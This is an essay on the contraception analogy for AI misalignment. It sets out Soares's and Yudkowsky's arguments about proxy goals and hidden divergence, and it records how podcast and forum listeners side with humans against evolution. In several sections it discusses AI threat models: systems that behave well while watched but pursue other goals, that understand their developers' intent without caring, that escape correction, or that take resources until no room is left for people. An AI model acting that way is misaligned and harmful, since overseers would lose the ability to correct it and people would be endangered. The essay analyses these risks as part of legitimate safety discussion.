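# Why listeners side with humans against evolution in the contraception analogy for AI misalignment

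## What is the contraception analogy meant to show?

The contraception analogy compares human evolution to the training of artificial intelligence. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it produced a species that invented contraception, which lets people have sex without passing on any. Those who warn about AI say that training a system for one thing may similarly lead to misalignment, in which the system pursues goals other than those its developers or users intended.

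Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, used the example early. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), he asked why evolution had produced brains that would invent condoms when it selected only for reproduction. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, was still using the example in 2025 on the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* The example is meant as a warning, but everyone who hears it is human, and some listeners are pleased that humans departed from what evolution had selected for.

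### How selection produces proxies

Inclusive genetic fitness measures how well an organism's genes spread, through its own offspring and those of its relatives. A sister's children count because she has a 50% chance of sharing any given variation in one's genome. Genes that raise fitness become more common over the generations, even if no organism understands the process or cares about it. Some writers say that evolution "tries" to maximize fitness. In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, the blogger dynomight defends the word as shorthand for this process, but grants that evolution is not an agent and has no goals.

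Evolutionary psychologists have long distinguished what selection favoured from what organisms pursue. Symons (1990) argued in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* that to call a trait an adaptation is to make a claim about the past. The human taste for sugar is an adaptation because it helped the ancestors who had it, whether or not it helps anyone now. Selection could also work only through features that organisms could detect. Symons's example is male attraction to youth. Selection could not have produced a detector for a woman's age itself, only for visible features that correlated with age over a very long time, but women in societies with contraception look young for longer than ancestral women did. The title of Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* summarises this view, which Yudkowsky credits to the psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides.

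A proxy, here, is something that correlated with fitness in the ancestral environment and that organisms pursue for its own sake. Yudkowsky argues that selection produced proxies instead of a direct desire for fitness mostly because of timing. Brains that learned from reward evolved millions of years before brains that could plan. An animal that cannot foresee winter cannot eat in order to survive it, but it can enjoy fat. When human brains later became able to reason about distant consequences, people used the ability to get more of what they already enjoyed. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), gives squirrels as a simple example. They hoard nuts much as a person scratches an itch, without thinking about descendants.

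Contraception exposes sex as a proxy for reproduction. For most of human history, people who acted on their desire for sex tended to have children. Contraception breaks that link but leaves the desire intact. An estimated 874 million women used a modern method in 2022, according to WHO's *Impact of contraceptive use on women's health and socioeconomic status*. According to UN DESA, two in three people live in a place where the average woman has fewer than two children.

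Contraception does not account for all of that decline. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, reviewed the rival explanations. The analogy relies on the view that human psychology evolved to strive for sex and status, and that contraception has now separated sex from reproduction. Colleran found almost no theoretical work on fertility decline from this angle. Other researchers think that parents have fewer children because market economies reward heavy investment in each one, or that small families spread as a cultural norm, partly because people copy those with prestige. Colleran does treat it as clear that the low fertility of rich countries does not maximize fitness. Some researchers have proposed that smaller families leave more descendants over several generations, but Colleran knew of no evidence for this. The comparison with AI requires only a gap between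 human behaviour and genetic fitness, whether or not contraception is the sole cause.

### The same roles in AI training

Developers make a modern AI system by running a program that repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, in whatever direction improves a score. The developers choose the score, but they do not write the goals, if any, that the finished system has.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) formalizes the comparison. It distinguishes the criterion a training process uses to select among possible systems from the criterion the resulting system, if it plans at all, uses to select among its own actions. The paper illustrates this distinction with evolution and the human brain, and gives a decision not to have children as an example of the two criteria diverging. A footnote describes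 the comparison as an evocative analogy that would not live up to intense scrutiny, and as "to some extent, an existence proof".

| Role | In human evolution | In AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Natural selection | AI developers, through a training process |
| Product | Humans | The AI system |
| Training objective | Inclusive genetic fitness | A score meant to reward helpful behaviour |
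| Proxy | Sex, sweet food | Signs that users are pleased |
| New option | Contraception | Ways to produce those signs without helping anyone |
| Who loses | Nobody who could mind, though fewer genes spread | The developers, and other people the AI affects |

Humans are the product in the middle column and the designer in the right-hand one. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives an example of the new option on the AI side, in which an AI with more power than it had in training might drug people so that they express happiness.

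Unlike evolution, AI developers intend something, and the score is their attempt to capture it. A system may therefore go wrong because it learned something other than the score, or because it learned the score faithfully but the score captured the intention poorly. Hubinger and colleagues call these the inner and outer alignment problems, respectively. Contraception bears on the inner problem, since nobody had an intention that fitness could misstate. Natural selection also differs from AI training in other ways. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also from the book's supplement, acknowledges this and advises care with biological analogies.

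### Four claims in one story

Soares's *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* complains that people who argue about the example conflate several claims, and asks for more separation between them. Speakers who bring up contraception often run together at least these four:

1. Training a system for a goal does not install that goal in it.
2. The gap can stay hidden until new options appear.
3. The designer may then be unable to correct it.
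4. The result is bad for the designer.

Contraception illustrates the claims about goals and hidden gaps. It only suggests the ones about correction and harm.

The best-supported claim is that training need not instill the goal it optimizes for. If people wanted above all to spread their genes, they would compete for places at sperm and egg banks. Instead, the banks have to pay donors, as *A lot of people want kids* points out in the book's supplement. A Dutch man who frequently donated sperm may have 1,000 biological children, and dynomight observes that no ordinary reproductive strategy comes close. Even the desire for children is not quite a desire to spread genes. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a safe treatment that replaces all of a child's DNA with other molecular machinery and gives the child a longer life free of illness. They expect most parents would eventually accept it.

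A single case like contraception refutes the idea that selecting for a goal always produces something that wants that goal, but it can't establish how often the failure happens or how far it goes. Kaj Sotala, who wrote *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, made this distinction in a reply to comments on the post. Sotala accepts the weak form of the argument from evolution, that behaviour may drift by some unknown amount in new conditions, but rejects the strong form, that the human record shows an AI will by default diverge catastrophically. Sotala notes that most people still want children and deliberately try to have them.

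dynomight made a rough attempt to measure the drift, listing seven aims that plausibly helped ancestral people reproduce, such as status, friendship and parenting, and scoring how strongly modern people still pursue each. The average came to 8.2 out of 10. These are admittedly made-up numbers, but they locate the gap well enough. People remain firmly attached to the proxies, and it is the connection between the proxies and fitness that has loosened.

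### Soares's two theories of early humans

On the podcast, Soares developed the claim about hidden gaps more carefully than the others. The host, Spencer Greenberg, had raised the natural objection that developers plainly had GPT-5 under better control than GPT-3, so they were presumably on course to solve the problem.

Soares answered by imagining an observer who watches humans in their ancestral environment and considers two theories. The first is that humans really care about reproductive fitness, and that this drives everything they do. The second is that they do not care much about fitness and will invent birth control once they have a technological civilization.

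Consider what the observer should expect to see. Humans who care about fitness will eat, mate and raise children. So will humans who care about food, sex and company, because in that environment those things lead to children. Both theories even predict that humans will reproduce more successfully as they get smarter, since intelligence helps with either aim. The observer can watch the population thrive for as long as he likes and be no wiser about its motives. In the notation of probability:

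odds after watching = odds before × P(success \| they care about fitness) / P(success \| they care about proxies)

If both theories predict success equally well, the fraction equals one and the odds don't change, so an observer who started at fifty-fifty stays there. Contraception does distinguish the theories, because only people who care about proxies have much reason to want it as a way to enjoy sex without having descendants. Soares concludes that if an AI would behave well in training whether it cared about the right things or about something that overlaps with them, its good behaviour there is likewise no evidence either way.

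Hubinger and colleagues give a simpler example with the same structure. Suppose a program learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training happens to be red. The goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward in every training maze. The difference shows only when the program enters a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

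If good behaviour fits both theories, it is no reason for confidence, but it is no reason for alarm either. Soares supports the pessimistic theory with other considerations, including theoretical arguments about training, the human precedent itself, and misbehaviour in edge cases. For example, a chatbot may say, when asked, that someone with symptoms of psychosis should get some sleep, and then encourage such a person's delusions in an actual conversation. He accepts that early humans would have shown edge cases too. An observer who saw them gorge on honeycomb might have suspected a sweet tooth. "Hidden" in the second claim therefore means hard to notice without knowing where to look. Sotala goes further and says it is misleading to imply that sex simply led to offspring until contraception severed the connection. If he is right, the observer had more evidence than Soares's version suggests.

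The fraction also equals one only while the theories agree about everything the observer can see. Developers can try to break the tie by building the maze with blue doors. Soares replies with a comparison to a nation that wants to know whether a candidate for dictator would be benevolent, so it makes him mock dictator of a small village for a week and watches him. He behaves impeccably, as either a benevolent or an ambitious candidate would. This is a fair point about tests, but it involves a candidate who knows he is being watched and has a reason to pretend. Contraception does not illustrate that, because early humans were not hiding anything.

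### Correction and harm

The claim about correction points towards what researchers call loss of control, a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace an AI system whose actions they object to. Evolution did not stop contraception, but it cannot notice a problem or object to one. Selection acts over generations, and on the mismatch account that Colleran describes, the two centuries of falling fertility are too short for human psychology to adapt. Yudkowsky thought that a billion more years of selection might well produce true fitness maximizers. In the human case, then, rapid invention outran a slow and blind process. Developers can look for trouble and retrain the system, and the history of birth control cannot show whether AI would outrun them too.

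One part of the human case carries over to AI. People now understand inclusive genetic fitness but have not made it their aim. If evolution could shout that it had wanted us to stick to the genes, Soares writes, we would not particularly care. An AI could likewise understand exactly what its developers had meant and not care. For the rest of the claim, he relies on evidence other than the human case. Researchers at MIRI looked for simple mathematical models of an AI that would let people re-aim it after a mistake, and they kept finding flaws in the proposed solutions. Soares also cites Elon Musk's attempt to make the chatbot Grok less "woke", after which Grok began calling itself MechaHitler.

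The comparison is weakest on harm to the designer. Contraception looks like a loss in terms of fitness, though a commenter on Soares's essay noted that if humans colonise the galaxy, they will have spread their genes far better than any other animal. Evolution also has no interests that contraception could damage. dynomight thinks it is probably good that evolution failed, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves tell readers to celebrate that evolution's clumsiness produced creatures who cherish love.

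The harm in the AI case therefore needs a separate argument, which Soares provides. He imagines an AI whose drives are related to helping people the way birth control is related to reproduction. Whatever its goal, it could probably achieve more of it with more energy and computers, and a sufficiently capable system would keep building until it left no room for people. They would die without any malice, as ants do when a skyscraper is built. That argument depends on how useful resources are for almost any goal and on how capable AI becomes, and the history of contraception has no bearing on either.

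## How do listeners respond to it?

No one is harmed in the contraception story, so listeners must decide for themselves whether it ended badly. Some decide it ended well. Others never judge the ending, because they dispute an earlier part of the story or get confused. Reactions on podcasts and forums fall into four kinds.

| Reaction | Gist of the remark | What the listener rejects |
|---|---|---|
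| Approval | Good for the humans | The suggestion that the outcome was bad |
| Denial | People still have children | The claim that humans diverged far |
| No designer | Evolution wants nothing | The idea that humans defied anyone |
| Confusion | What does this have to do with chatbots? | Nothing yet |

Only approval can lead to the sympathy response, and the listener must first extend that approval from humans to a misaligned AI. Denial is closer to the opposite of sympathy, since someone who points out that people still have children is defending evolution's record as a designer.

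The evidence for all four is anecdotal. It comes from podcast hosts, who raise objections as part of their job and may not hold them, from members of forums where people already argue about AI, and from the small share of viewers who leave comments. Some of it is second-hand, such as a forum member's account of what a friend thought. No one appears to have surveyed people on whether they side with the humans in the story, so the frequency of the sympathy response is unknown. Still, a long transcript can show how one listener moves from denial to approval, and the best example is from 2023.

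### Children without DNA

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Yudkowsky the day after *Time* published Yudkowsky's call for a moratorium on further AI training runs. Patel first denied that humans have become "orthogonal" to evolution, claiming that what they want is still roughly what selection favored. He said most people want children, have them and look after their relatives. He granted that selection would favor fewer condoms and more sperm banks, but said there are billions of people and there will be more.

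Yudkowsky replied that humans drift further from genetic fitness as they get smarter, because intelligence gives them options their ancestors never had. As an example, he described an early version of the DNA-replacing treatment that he and Soares later put to their readers. The children would be much healthier, a bit smarter and a bit more cheerful, and they would still resemble their parents. Yudkowsky thought many people who want children would choose the treatment, since it gives them more of what they want from children than copying DNA does.

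Patel raised several objections. He said that a gene copied into another material is still a copied gene, so evolution would have lost nothing. Yudkowsky answered that the treatment would not save the information at all. Patel then predicted that most people would refuse it. Yudkowsky put this down to the strangeness of the idea and asked whether people would really choose sicker children out of a sentimental attachment to one particular molecule if all their friends were using the treatment. Patel thought they would, but admitted that nobody knows. He preferred to rely on the existing evidence that people already live far outside the ancestral environment and still have children. Yudkowsky said this was only because nobody had yet offered them everything they want from children without the DNA.

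He also teased Patel, saying that Patel could use PCR, a standard laboratory method for copying DNA, to fill a gallon jar with his own. He asked whether Patel was doing that, then said, "Misaligned. Misaligned."

Patel replied that he was "down with transhumanism", the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits, and that his own children would get the new cells. Yudkowsky observed that they were now talking about hypothetical other people who would make the wrong choice. Patel would not call it wrong, only different. Yudkowsky said he had more faith in normal people than Patel did, and noted that both people in the room had accepted the offer. Patel maintained that other people were not stupid, but just weren't "weirdos like me and you".

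About six minutes passed between the claim that humans have stayed close to evolution's aim and a personal promise to abandon that aim.

The offer works well as a demonstration about goals because it separates wanting children from wanting to spread genes, much as the maze with blue doors separates its two goals. Yudkowsky learned something about what Patel wanted that he could never have learned from seeing Patel raise an ordinary family.

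But the offer demonstrates the divergence only if listeners openly endorse it. Patel accepted the treatment because it sounded good for his children. Yudkowsky gave him no reason to regret what evolution would lose, and said he would take the offer himself. A listener in Patel's position has just seen an example of misalignment in which the misaligned one is a parent doing right by a child. If that listener is then told that an AI will relate to its developers as this parent relates to evolution, the comparison does not sound much like a threat.

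Like the offer of healthy children, a less pleasant offer in Soares's *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* does not get readers to take evolution's side. Soares asks whether they would welcome being killed so that something could use their atoms to promote their genetic fitness, or would find the idea abhorrent. He says he would gladly make the trade if the atoms went towards what he himself values, but not for genetic fitness. Readers who recoil show that they do not care much about fitness, but they are still siding with themselves against evolution.

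Patel also objected to the evidence, because the offer is imaginary and he thought expectations should start from how people behave now. Yudkowsky replied that, by this logic, no calendar would ever show 2024, since none ever had. Patel answered that there are strong reasons to expect the next year to arrive, whereas human preferences are harder to predict. He wouldn't assume, for example, that people would accept four eyes for better depth perception. Yudkowsky agreed about the eyes, because people have no established wish for more of them, but said they do have an established wish for healthier children and go to some lengths to satisfy it. Patel said they would have to wait and see. He was right to hold out on this point, because although the agreement of two enthusiasts in a studio is decent evidence about themselves, it is weak evidence about parents in general.

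### The weak god

Patel also argued that AI developers are better placed than evolution was, because they work deliberately and in small steps and can partly see what they are making. He compared them to "a weak god who is just slightly omniscient" and who could strike down any man he saw pulling out. Yudkowsky had already objected that nobody was being careful and deliberate yet, though he let Patel assume they were for the sake of argument.

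A little later Patel gave a fuller version, in which members of an ancestral tribe who start to seek power before realizing they should hide it are killed, while the friendly and cooperative members have children. He meant this to represent training with human feedback, in which developers see a system's behaviour and reward what they like. Yudkowsky worried that such breeding works better when the things being bred are stupider than the breeder and stay in the environment where they were bred.

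Patel offered the god as reassurance, and the argument is reasonable, because evolution could not watch anybody and developers can. But the image probably has the opposite effect on listeners. It gives evolution's role to someone who kills men for practising withdrawal, much as God kills Onan in the Book of Genesis. Few modern listeners will want the god to be better at catching them.

The same argument can be made without a tyrant. In *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), a podcast episode from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank, the host Jon Bateman remarked that when humans rose to power, no smarter entity was there to study them, tinker with them and keep a finger on a "big red button". An AI, he said, would have to rise under close scrutiny. Soares conceded that this gives people more of a chance, but not a large one, because a method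 for controlling AI must eventually work on a system that could escape if the method failed. Bateman's version keeps Patel's point about oversight but leaves out the contraception and the killing, so it has no sympathetic victim.

### "Some decoupling"

In the Patel interview, Yudkowsky had to coax out the approval, but Jacob Cannell offered it unprompted later in 2023, in a post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI risk. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that humans are a success by evolution's measure because there are so many of them. A commenter named TekhneMakre objected that people plainly do not spread their genes as widely as they could, often know this, and carry on regardless.

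Elsewhere in the thread, another commenter wondered whether humans might one day upload their brains into computers, which would presumably leave no DNA to count. Cannell agreed that people might drift from their genes in future and added that "we'd hope that there is some decoupling eventually", since otherwise people would just be fruitful and multiply forever. TekhneMakre asked whether this hope was itself misalignment with evolution.

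Cannell said that he wanted to leave behind biology and genes, not evolution, and that ideas and technology would go on evolving without them. TekhneMakre replied that the original argument was about biological evolution, and that a product of biological evolution who hopes for something it would not select is misaligned with it. Cannell then conceded that he was "somewhat misaligned" when measured by literal DNA, but not completely, because he was having children. He also thought the point irrelevant, because his argument was about species and he is not a species.

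Like Yudkowsky with the jar of DNA, TekhneMakre took something the other person was pleased about and relabeled it as the problem. Cannell accepted part of the label and was no more worried than before. His remark is better evidence of approval than Patel's, since nobody had made him an attractive offer. He was defending evolution's success at the time and mentioned his hope of getting away from evolution only in passing. But he also writes about a "posthuman goal" of moving beyond biology, so his hopes are little evidence of what the average listener wants.

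TekhneMakre sides with humans at least as firmly. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (TekhneMakre and Cannell, 2023), a dialogue that grew out of the thread, TekhneMakre gives four signs that people are not trying to maximize fitness. Men are rarely keen to donate sperm. Many couples avoid pregnancy although they could raise a child. The thought of a humanity made up entirely of copies of oneself is revolting. And TekhneMakre, presumably along with others, is "actively hoping and plotting" to end the regime in which copies of DNA increase. TekhneMakre adds that people's revulsion at Genghis Khan, perhaps the best-known candidate for a human who did maximize fitness, shows something about what they really care about.

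Two of those four signs are feelings of distaste for evolution's aim, and they come from the person defending the warning. Yudkowsky and Soares approve of the humans too, so approval is evidently compatible with worry about AI. A communicator therefore can't tell from a listener's approval of contraception alone whether the listener has drawn any conclusion about AI.

Nobody in these exchanges concludes that an AI would be right to abandon human aims because humans were right to abandon evolution's. Patel did find "evidence for hope" in the human case, but his reason was that humans had stayed near evolution's aim, and he never suggested that an AI would be right to leave ours. Cannell hoped that humans would drift from their genes, but he did not welcome an AI drifting from humans. A commenter on *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* asked him whether he would count it as success if a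 single superintelligent AI came to power and cared about human welfare only as much as a randomly chosen person cares about having as many descendants as possible. Cannell said no, because the risk of disaster would be fairly high. He expected things to go better mainly because he expected many AI systems to share power, with their differences averaging out.

Listeners' approval of the humans in the analogy is well documented, at least among people who enjoy this sort of argument. The full sympathy response, in which listeners extend that approval to AI, is harder to find in transcripts. It may be rare, or the listeners who have it may change the subject instead of debating it on a podcast.

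### "People still have children"

Denial is easier to find. Soares anticipates it in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, where he voices the objection that people care about children, many care a lot about having them, and surely that is pretty close to caring about fitness. Cannell adds that contraception isn't new. He says people had something like condoms 5,000 years ago, and perhaps herbal methods from the beginning, and the species multiplied anyway. A commenter under his post joked that, from evolution's point of view, this is like people switching on a superintelligent AI and remarking that it hasn't killed them yet.

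Yascha Mounk gave a subtler response in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, a late 2025 episode of his podcast. Soares had just used birth control, ice cream and Oreo cookies as examples, and Mounk accepted that all of them were misalignment. He thought the damage was limited, though. He worries that contraception is causing depopulation, but said there is a long time to fix it. If nobody does, some very religious groups may outbreed everyone else, which he would not love as a secular person, but humans would survive. He called obesity a problem too, but said that on the whole the species is "doing fine". He asked why an AI's misalignment should be catastrophic when humans' is not.

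Mounk's response looks like denial, since his complaint is about how far humans diverged, but he judges the divergence by what matters to humans, the product of evolution. He asks whether humans are thriving, whether they will survive and whether a secular person would like the result. He mentions falling births only as a difficulty for human societies, not as a loss of fitness. Applying his test to AI would mean asking whether the AI is thriving, which would not reassure its developers. Mounk didn't draw that conclusion, and his next question was about whether AI would go on pleasing us. He seems to have taken the human point of view without noticing, because it is his own. Listeners can reach the sympathy response this way without feeling that they have taken a side.

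Soares replied that junk food is a convenient example because people themselves disapprove of it, but that this makes human misalignment look like a few bad habits. Much of it, he said, is behaviour that people endorse. People depart from what evolution selected for when they spend more on a delicious, healthy meal than reproduction requires, or spend an evening with their family instead of going to a sperm bank. Art and laughter are departures too. Soares added that genes are partly why people age and why viruses can infect them, and that if technology offered an upgrade without those weaknesses, many people would switch, and more would in later generations.

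He then said that an AI will probably approve of many of its own drives too, and that those drives may have as little to do with being helpful as a pleasant evening with friends has to do with spreading genes.

This is a better use of the listener's approval than Yudkowsky made of Patel's. It treats the approval as a forecast of how an AI would feel about its own goals. Someone who says "I know, I'm just doing this other thing instead" about sperm banks can then imagine a machine saying the same. But this only partly answers Mounk's question of why the result would be a catastrophe, since an AI could be content with its odd drives and do little harm. Mounk said he would keep some objections for later and moved on to whether people could just switch off the data centres.

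### "It's just what's happening"

Some listeners reject the analogy because it gives evolution a point of view. A commenter on *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* argued that natural selection will go on whatever people do, so they "can never be misaligned with it". Another commenter there saw no reason to expect genes to "want" the bodies they build to care about genetic success. Genes have been copied an enormous number of times without building bodies that care about it.

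One LessWrong writer made a similar complaint about the offer of children without DNA, arguing that evolution is as mechanical as a rock rolling downhill and acts on whatever information replicates well. On this view, the treatment would be fully consistent with evolution if children with the new cells could survive and reproduce as well as before. The writer concluded that "we broke free of evolution" does not imply "AI can break free of us", because people, unlike evolution, can foresee a breakaway and try to prevent it.

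TekhneMakre came round to part of this view during the dialogue with Cannell. TekhneMakre had been arguing that humans are misaligned with evolution, but now thought that the word did not fit, because evolution does not plan and has no preferences about the long-run future. A program that searches for faster chip layouts is in the same position. It pushes hard towards one result and has no stake in anything else. TekhneMakre proposed two terms to replace the one:

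- A system is *selection-misaligned* if a powerful process selected it for one thing and it pursues another.
- A system is *values-misaligned* if an agent made it and it goes on to trample that agent's goals.

Humans are misaligned with evolution only in the sense that they don't pursue what it selected for, because evolution has no values for them to violate. A rogue AI could be misaligned with its developers in that sense and also violate their values.

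TekhneMakre thought the original argument still holds with that correction. Cannell was not persuaded, and answered that evolution is an optimizer in the general sense, because it reliably pushes populations in a direction, and that this direction is its goal. The dispute over definitions matters less to a listener than its effect on the story. Without a designer, humans had no master to escape, so contraception stops looking like a liberation and the story loses much of what people cheer for. It also loses its victim, and the speaker's warning becomes a true but rather dry statement about selection.

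Some listeners object that "evolution doesn't want anything." They are not expressing sympathy for anyone, so a speaker who responds as though they had welcomed rogue AI has misread the remark.

### Losing the thread

Ezra Klein, a columnist at *The New York Times*, interviewed Yudkowsky on *The Ezra Klein Show* in October 2025, for an audience mostly outside AI forums. One of the questions listed in the episode notes is why Yudkowsky thinks he has not persuaded more people. Listeners soon suggested some reasons.

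A LessWrong member found the comments on the video disheartening. Many viewers called Yudkowsky confusing and said he answered everything too technically or with metaphors, in sentences that were hard to follow. Another member's friend, a fan of Klein's, said unprompted that he had been lost. That member was frustrated for most of the episode, because Yudkowsky seemed to answer Klein's questions with analogies that had no obvious relation to them.

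As LessWrong members summarized it, Klein's main challenge was that companies can already get AI systems to do roughly what people want most of the time, so continued feedback and gradual improvement might be enough. One member thought Yudkowsky had too much disdain for this idea to engage with it. Klein was asking about correction, the part of the warning that the contraception analogy illustrates least. A listener who is waiting to hear about feedback and instead hears about human ancestors understandably might lose track of the argument.

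One LessWrong member blamed the evolution analogy in particular. It had persuaded this member, for whom evolution had long been central to making sense of the world. But the member suspected that most people learned about evolution once and do not use it in their thinking. They have no ready picture of a blind process that pushes hard towards one result and produces minds that want another, so to follow the comparison they must learn two unfamiliar things and then see that they are alike. The member advised finding other rhetorical tools.

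If that diagnosis is right, a confused listener needs more explanation, but a sympathetic one needs something else, because they already understand the human half of the story. Explaining evolution's side at greater length may even lead confused listeners to approve of what the humans did, once they see what the humans escaped. Patel said "I think I understand" shortly after promising his children the new cells.

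LessWrong members passed on complaints about the Klein interview, but none came from somebody who had sided with the humans or with AI. Other reactions were positive. Another member called the episode close to ideal for outsiders and planned to send it to sceptical acquaintances, and someone reported that a girlfriend's boss, who had started with no set opinion, found it convincing.

Lack of time may have been part of the problem. A LessWrong member who had been impressed by Yudkowsky elsewhere thought that he does better in long interviews, where he can learn how the other person thinks and tailor an analogy to them. Yudkowsky and Patel spent about thirteen minutes on whether humans had strayed from evolution's aim. The journalist Robert Wright, who has written several books that draw on evolution, spent nearly twelve minutes on the subject in a conversation with the AI-safety advocate Liron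 Shapira that month. NonZero Newsletter (2025) titled the segment "Decoding Yudkowsky's key Darwinian metaphor".

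## Why do people take the humans' side?

No one seems to have asked listeners why they side with the humans, so any explanation is partly guesswork. Four causes look plausible: listeners are human, most people already approve of contraception, evolution can't be harmed, and popular science had presented the same story as a liberation for three decades before Yudkowsky wrote about condoms. There is good evidence for each of these facts, but it is an inference that they cause the reaction.

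### The listener is one of the humans

People judge evolution's failure by values they got from that failure. Yudkowsky described this circularity in *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow* (2008), a dialogue in which one voice marvels that something as cruel as natural selection made creatures capable of love. "It doesn't take much to be nicer than evolution," the voice says. Evolution lets elephants starve when they run out of teeth, and it does nothing to dull the pain of a dying gazelle, because that pain no longer affects reproduction.

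The other voice answers that this is no coincidence. Humans evolved to care about life and happiness, which evolution does not optimize for, and then they look back and find it wonderful that evolution produced minds that care about them. The first voice falls back on calling the result a moral miracle. The second accepts the phrase if it means a miracle by the standards of the morality that resulted. Presumably a species with quite different values could look back on its own origins just as fondly.

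Neither voice treats this as a reason to value love less. The second can explain why people find flowers beautiful, but still enjoys them as much as anyone. On this view, a listener who is glad that humans turned out as they did is not making a mistake, but an outsider would have no reason to share that gladness.

*Thou Art Godshatter* makes the same point by imagining that evolution had succeeded in making agents who care only about inclusive genetic fitness. They have sex only to reproduce, and they give up candy once it stops helping them do so. Women past menopause look after their grandchildren until they become too sick to be worth feeding, then kill themselves. Yudkowsky says you can't call these agents humans. Few listeners would want to be one, and humans who use contraception look very appealing by comparison.

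In the essay, Yudkowsky openly welcomes evolution's failure. Its single goal broke into "a thousand shards of desire", such as music, friendship and the love of learning, and he writes, "And this is well, I think, though I'm a human who says so." The last clause acknowledges that his judgment is circular, since he is a human approving of human desires. He also asks "So what?" about the fact that evolution gave people the tastes by which they find its goal dull.

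Humans judge by human values, almost by definition, but this may not be enough to explain the reaction to the analogy, because people don't approve of everything that humans do against their genes' interests. In an essay for Discover magazine, the psychologist Steven Pinker listed behaviour that makes no sense if people are trying to spread their genes: they use contraception, adopt unrelated children, take vows of celibacy and postpone having children to get ahead at work, while some sell their blood to buy movie tickets or go without food to buy heroin. These are all failures by the measure of fitness, but people don't take pride in someone going hungry to buy heroin. To side with the humans, listeners must also like the particular thing that the humans did.

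### What contraception means to people

Listeners usually approve of contraception. In regular Gallup polls since 2012, about nine in ten Americans have called birth control morally acceptable. People associate it with finishing an education, having children when they can afford them and avoiding dangerous pregnancies. So when a speaker uses contraception as an example of something going wrong, most of the audience sees it as an achievement. The same argument would probably get a different reception if the example were heroin, but this is a guess.

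Some people do object to contraception, and they may hear the analogy differently. Pope Paul VI's encyclical *Humanae Vitae* (1968) teaches that every act of marital intercourse must remain open to new life, because God joined the two meanings of sex, union and procreation, and people may not separate them. Many Catholics reject this teaching. Those who accept it already believe that a designer gave sex a purpose and that people have used their cleverness to get the pleasure without fulfilling the purpose. This is much closer to the speaker's intended point than what a secular listener hears, because God, unlike natural selection, has intentions that people can defy.

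Such a listener may still resist the analogy because it puts natural selection in God's place. The analogy is also imperfect because the encyclical objects to certain means of avoiding children, not to small families as such. It lets couples with serious reasons space their children by having sex only on infertile days. The means make no difference to fitness, though, since a couple who avoid children this way leave no more descendants than a couple who use the pill.

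People who worry about falling birth rates, such as Mounk, who raised depopulation with Soares, may also think the story ends badly. They worry about empty schools, a shrinking workforce and old people with nobody to look after them, not about the genes. They disapprove of what the humans did but still judge it from the humans' side. They could take the story as a warning that a clever species can harm itself, rather than that a designer can lose out to its product.

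All this is inference from what these groups believe. Apart from Mounk, they hardly appear in the published arguments about the analogy, which are mostly among secular people who like technology. Approval may therefore be higher in those arguments than it would be among churchgoers.

### Nobody is wronged

Someone has interests if things can go better or worse for them, which seems to require being able to feel or want something. Natural selection cannot do either, so it is no worse off when a couple uses a condom. The same is true of genes, which are stretches of DNA.

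Biologists talk about what genes are "for", but Pinker, in his Discover essay, calls the goals of genes metaphorical and warns readers not to mistake them for their own "deepest, truest, most hidden motives". On this account, people who use contraception are not frustrating even a secret wish of their own.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a post criticizing the analogy, suggests a way to make the argument without giving evolution any goals. It uses the term "loss function", which is the score that a training process reduces. Humans don't want to minimize evolution's loss function, so perhaps AIs will not want to minimize theirs. This wording preserves the argument, and it is hard to imagine anyone siding with the humans when they hear it.

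Few speakers put it that way, because it is awkward to say. A commenter on the post blames human languages, whose grammar usually calls for somebody doing something, so describing an impersonal force accurately takes many extra words. Yudkowsky's *An Alien God* describes an older habit of seeing purpose in things like a rabbit's legs or a fox's jaws. Before Darwin, it was reasonable to infer that somebody had intended them. Yudkowsky's nicknames for evolution, which include "the Evolution Fairy" and "the blind idiot god", are jokes about this habit, but they also turn evolution into a character that listeners can dislike.

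Listeners see evolution as a villain that can't be wronged. Suppose instead that a grandmother longed for great-grandchildren, but her grandchildren used contraception and had none. Most people would still say the grandchildren were entitled to choose, but they would also feel some sympathy for the grandmother. They might feel more if she had paid for everyone's education in the hope of a large family. Evolution has no such claim to sympathy, so listeners approve of the humans without reservation.

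Evolution clearly has no interests, but it is a guess that this affects listeners' sympathies. If the guess is right, listeners who have just heard a story in which nobody lost anything may be slow, when the analogy turns to AI, to think of the people a misaligned AI would affect, who do have interests.

### Rebels against the genes

Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976) made humans the heroes in a conflict with their genes long before people used that conflict to warn about AI. Dawkins describes living things as machines that genes build for their own survival, and the last chapter of the first edition extends the idea to memes, his word for ideas that spread by copying. Dawkins argues that genes and memes have no foresight, so selection favors a short-term advantage even when everyone would gain in the long run by giving it up. People can foresee the long-term gain and agree to work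 toward it. The chapter ends with "We, alone on earth, can rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators," although Dawkins calls these replicators unconscious and blind a page earlier.

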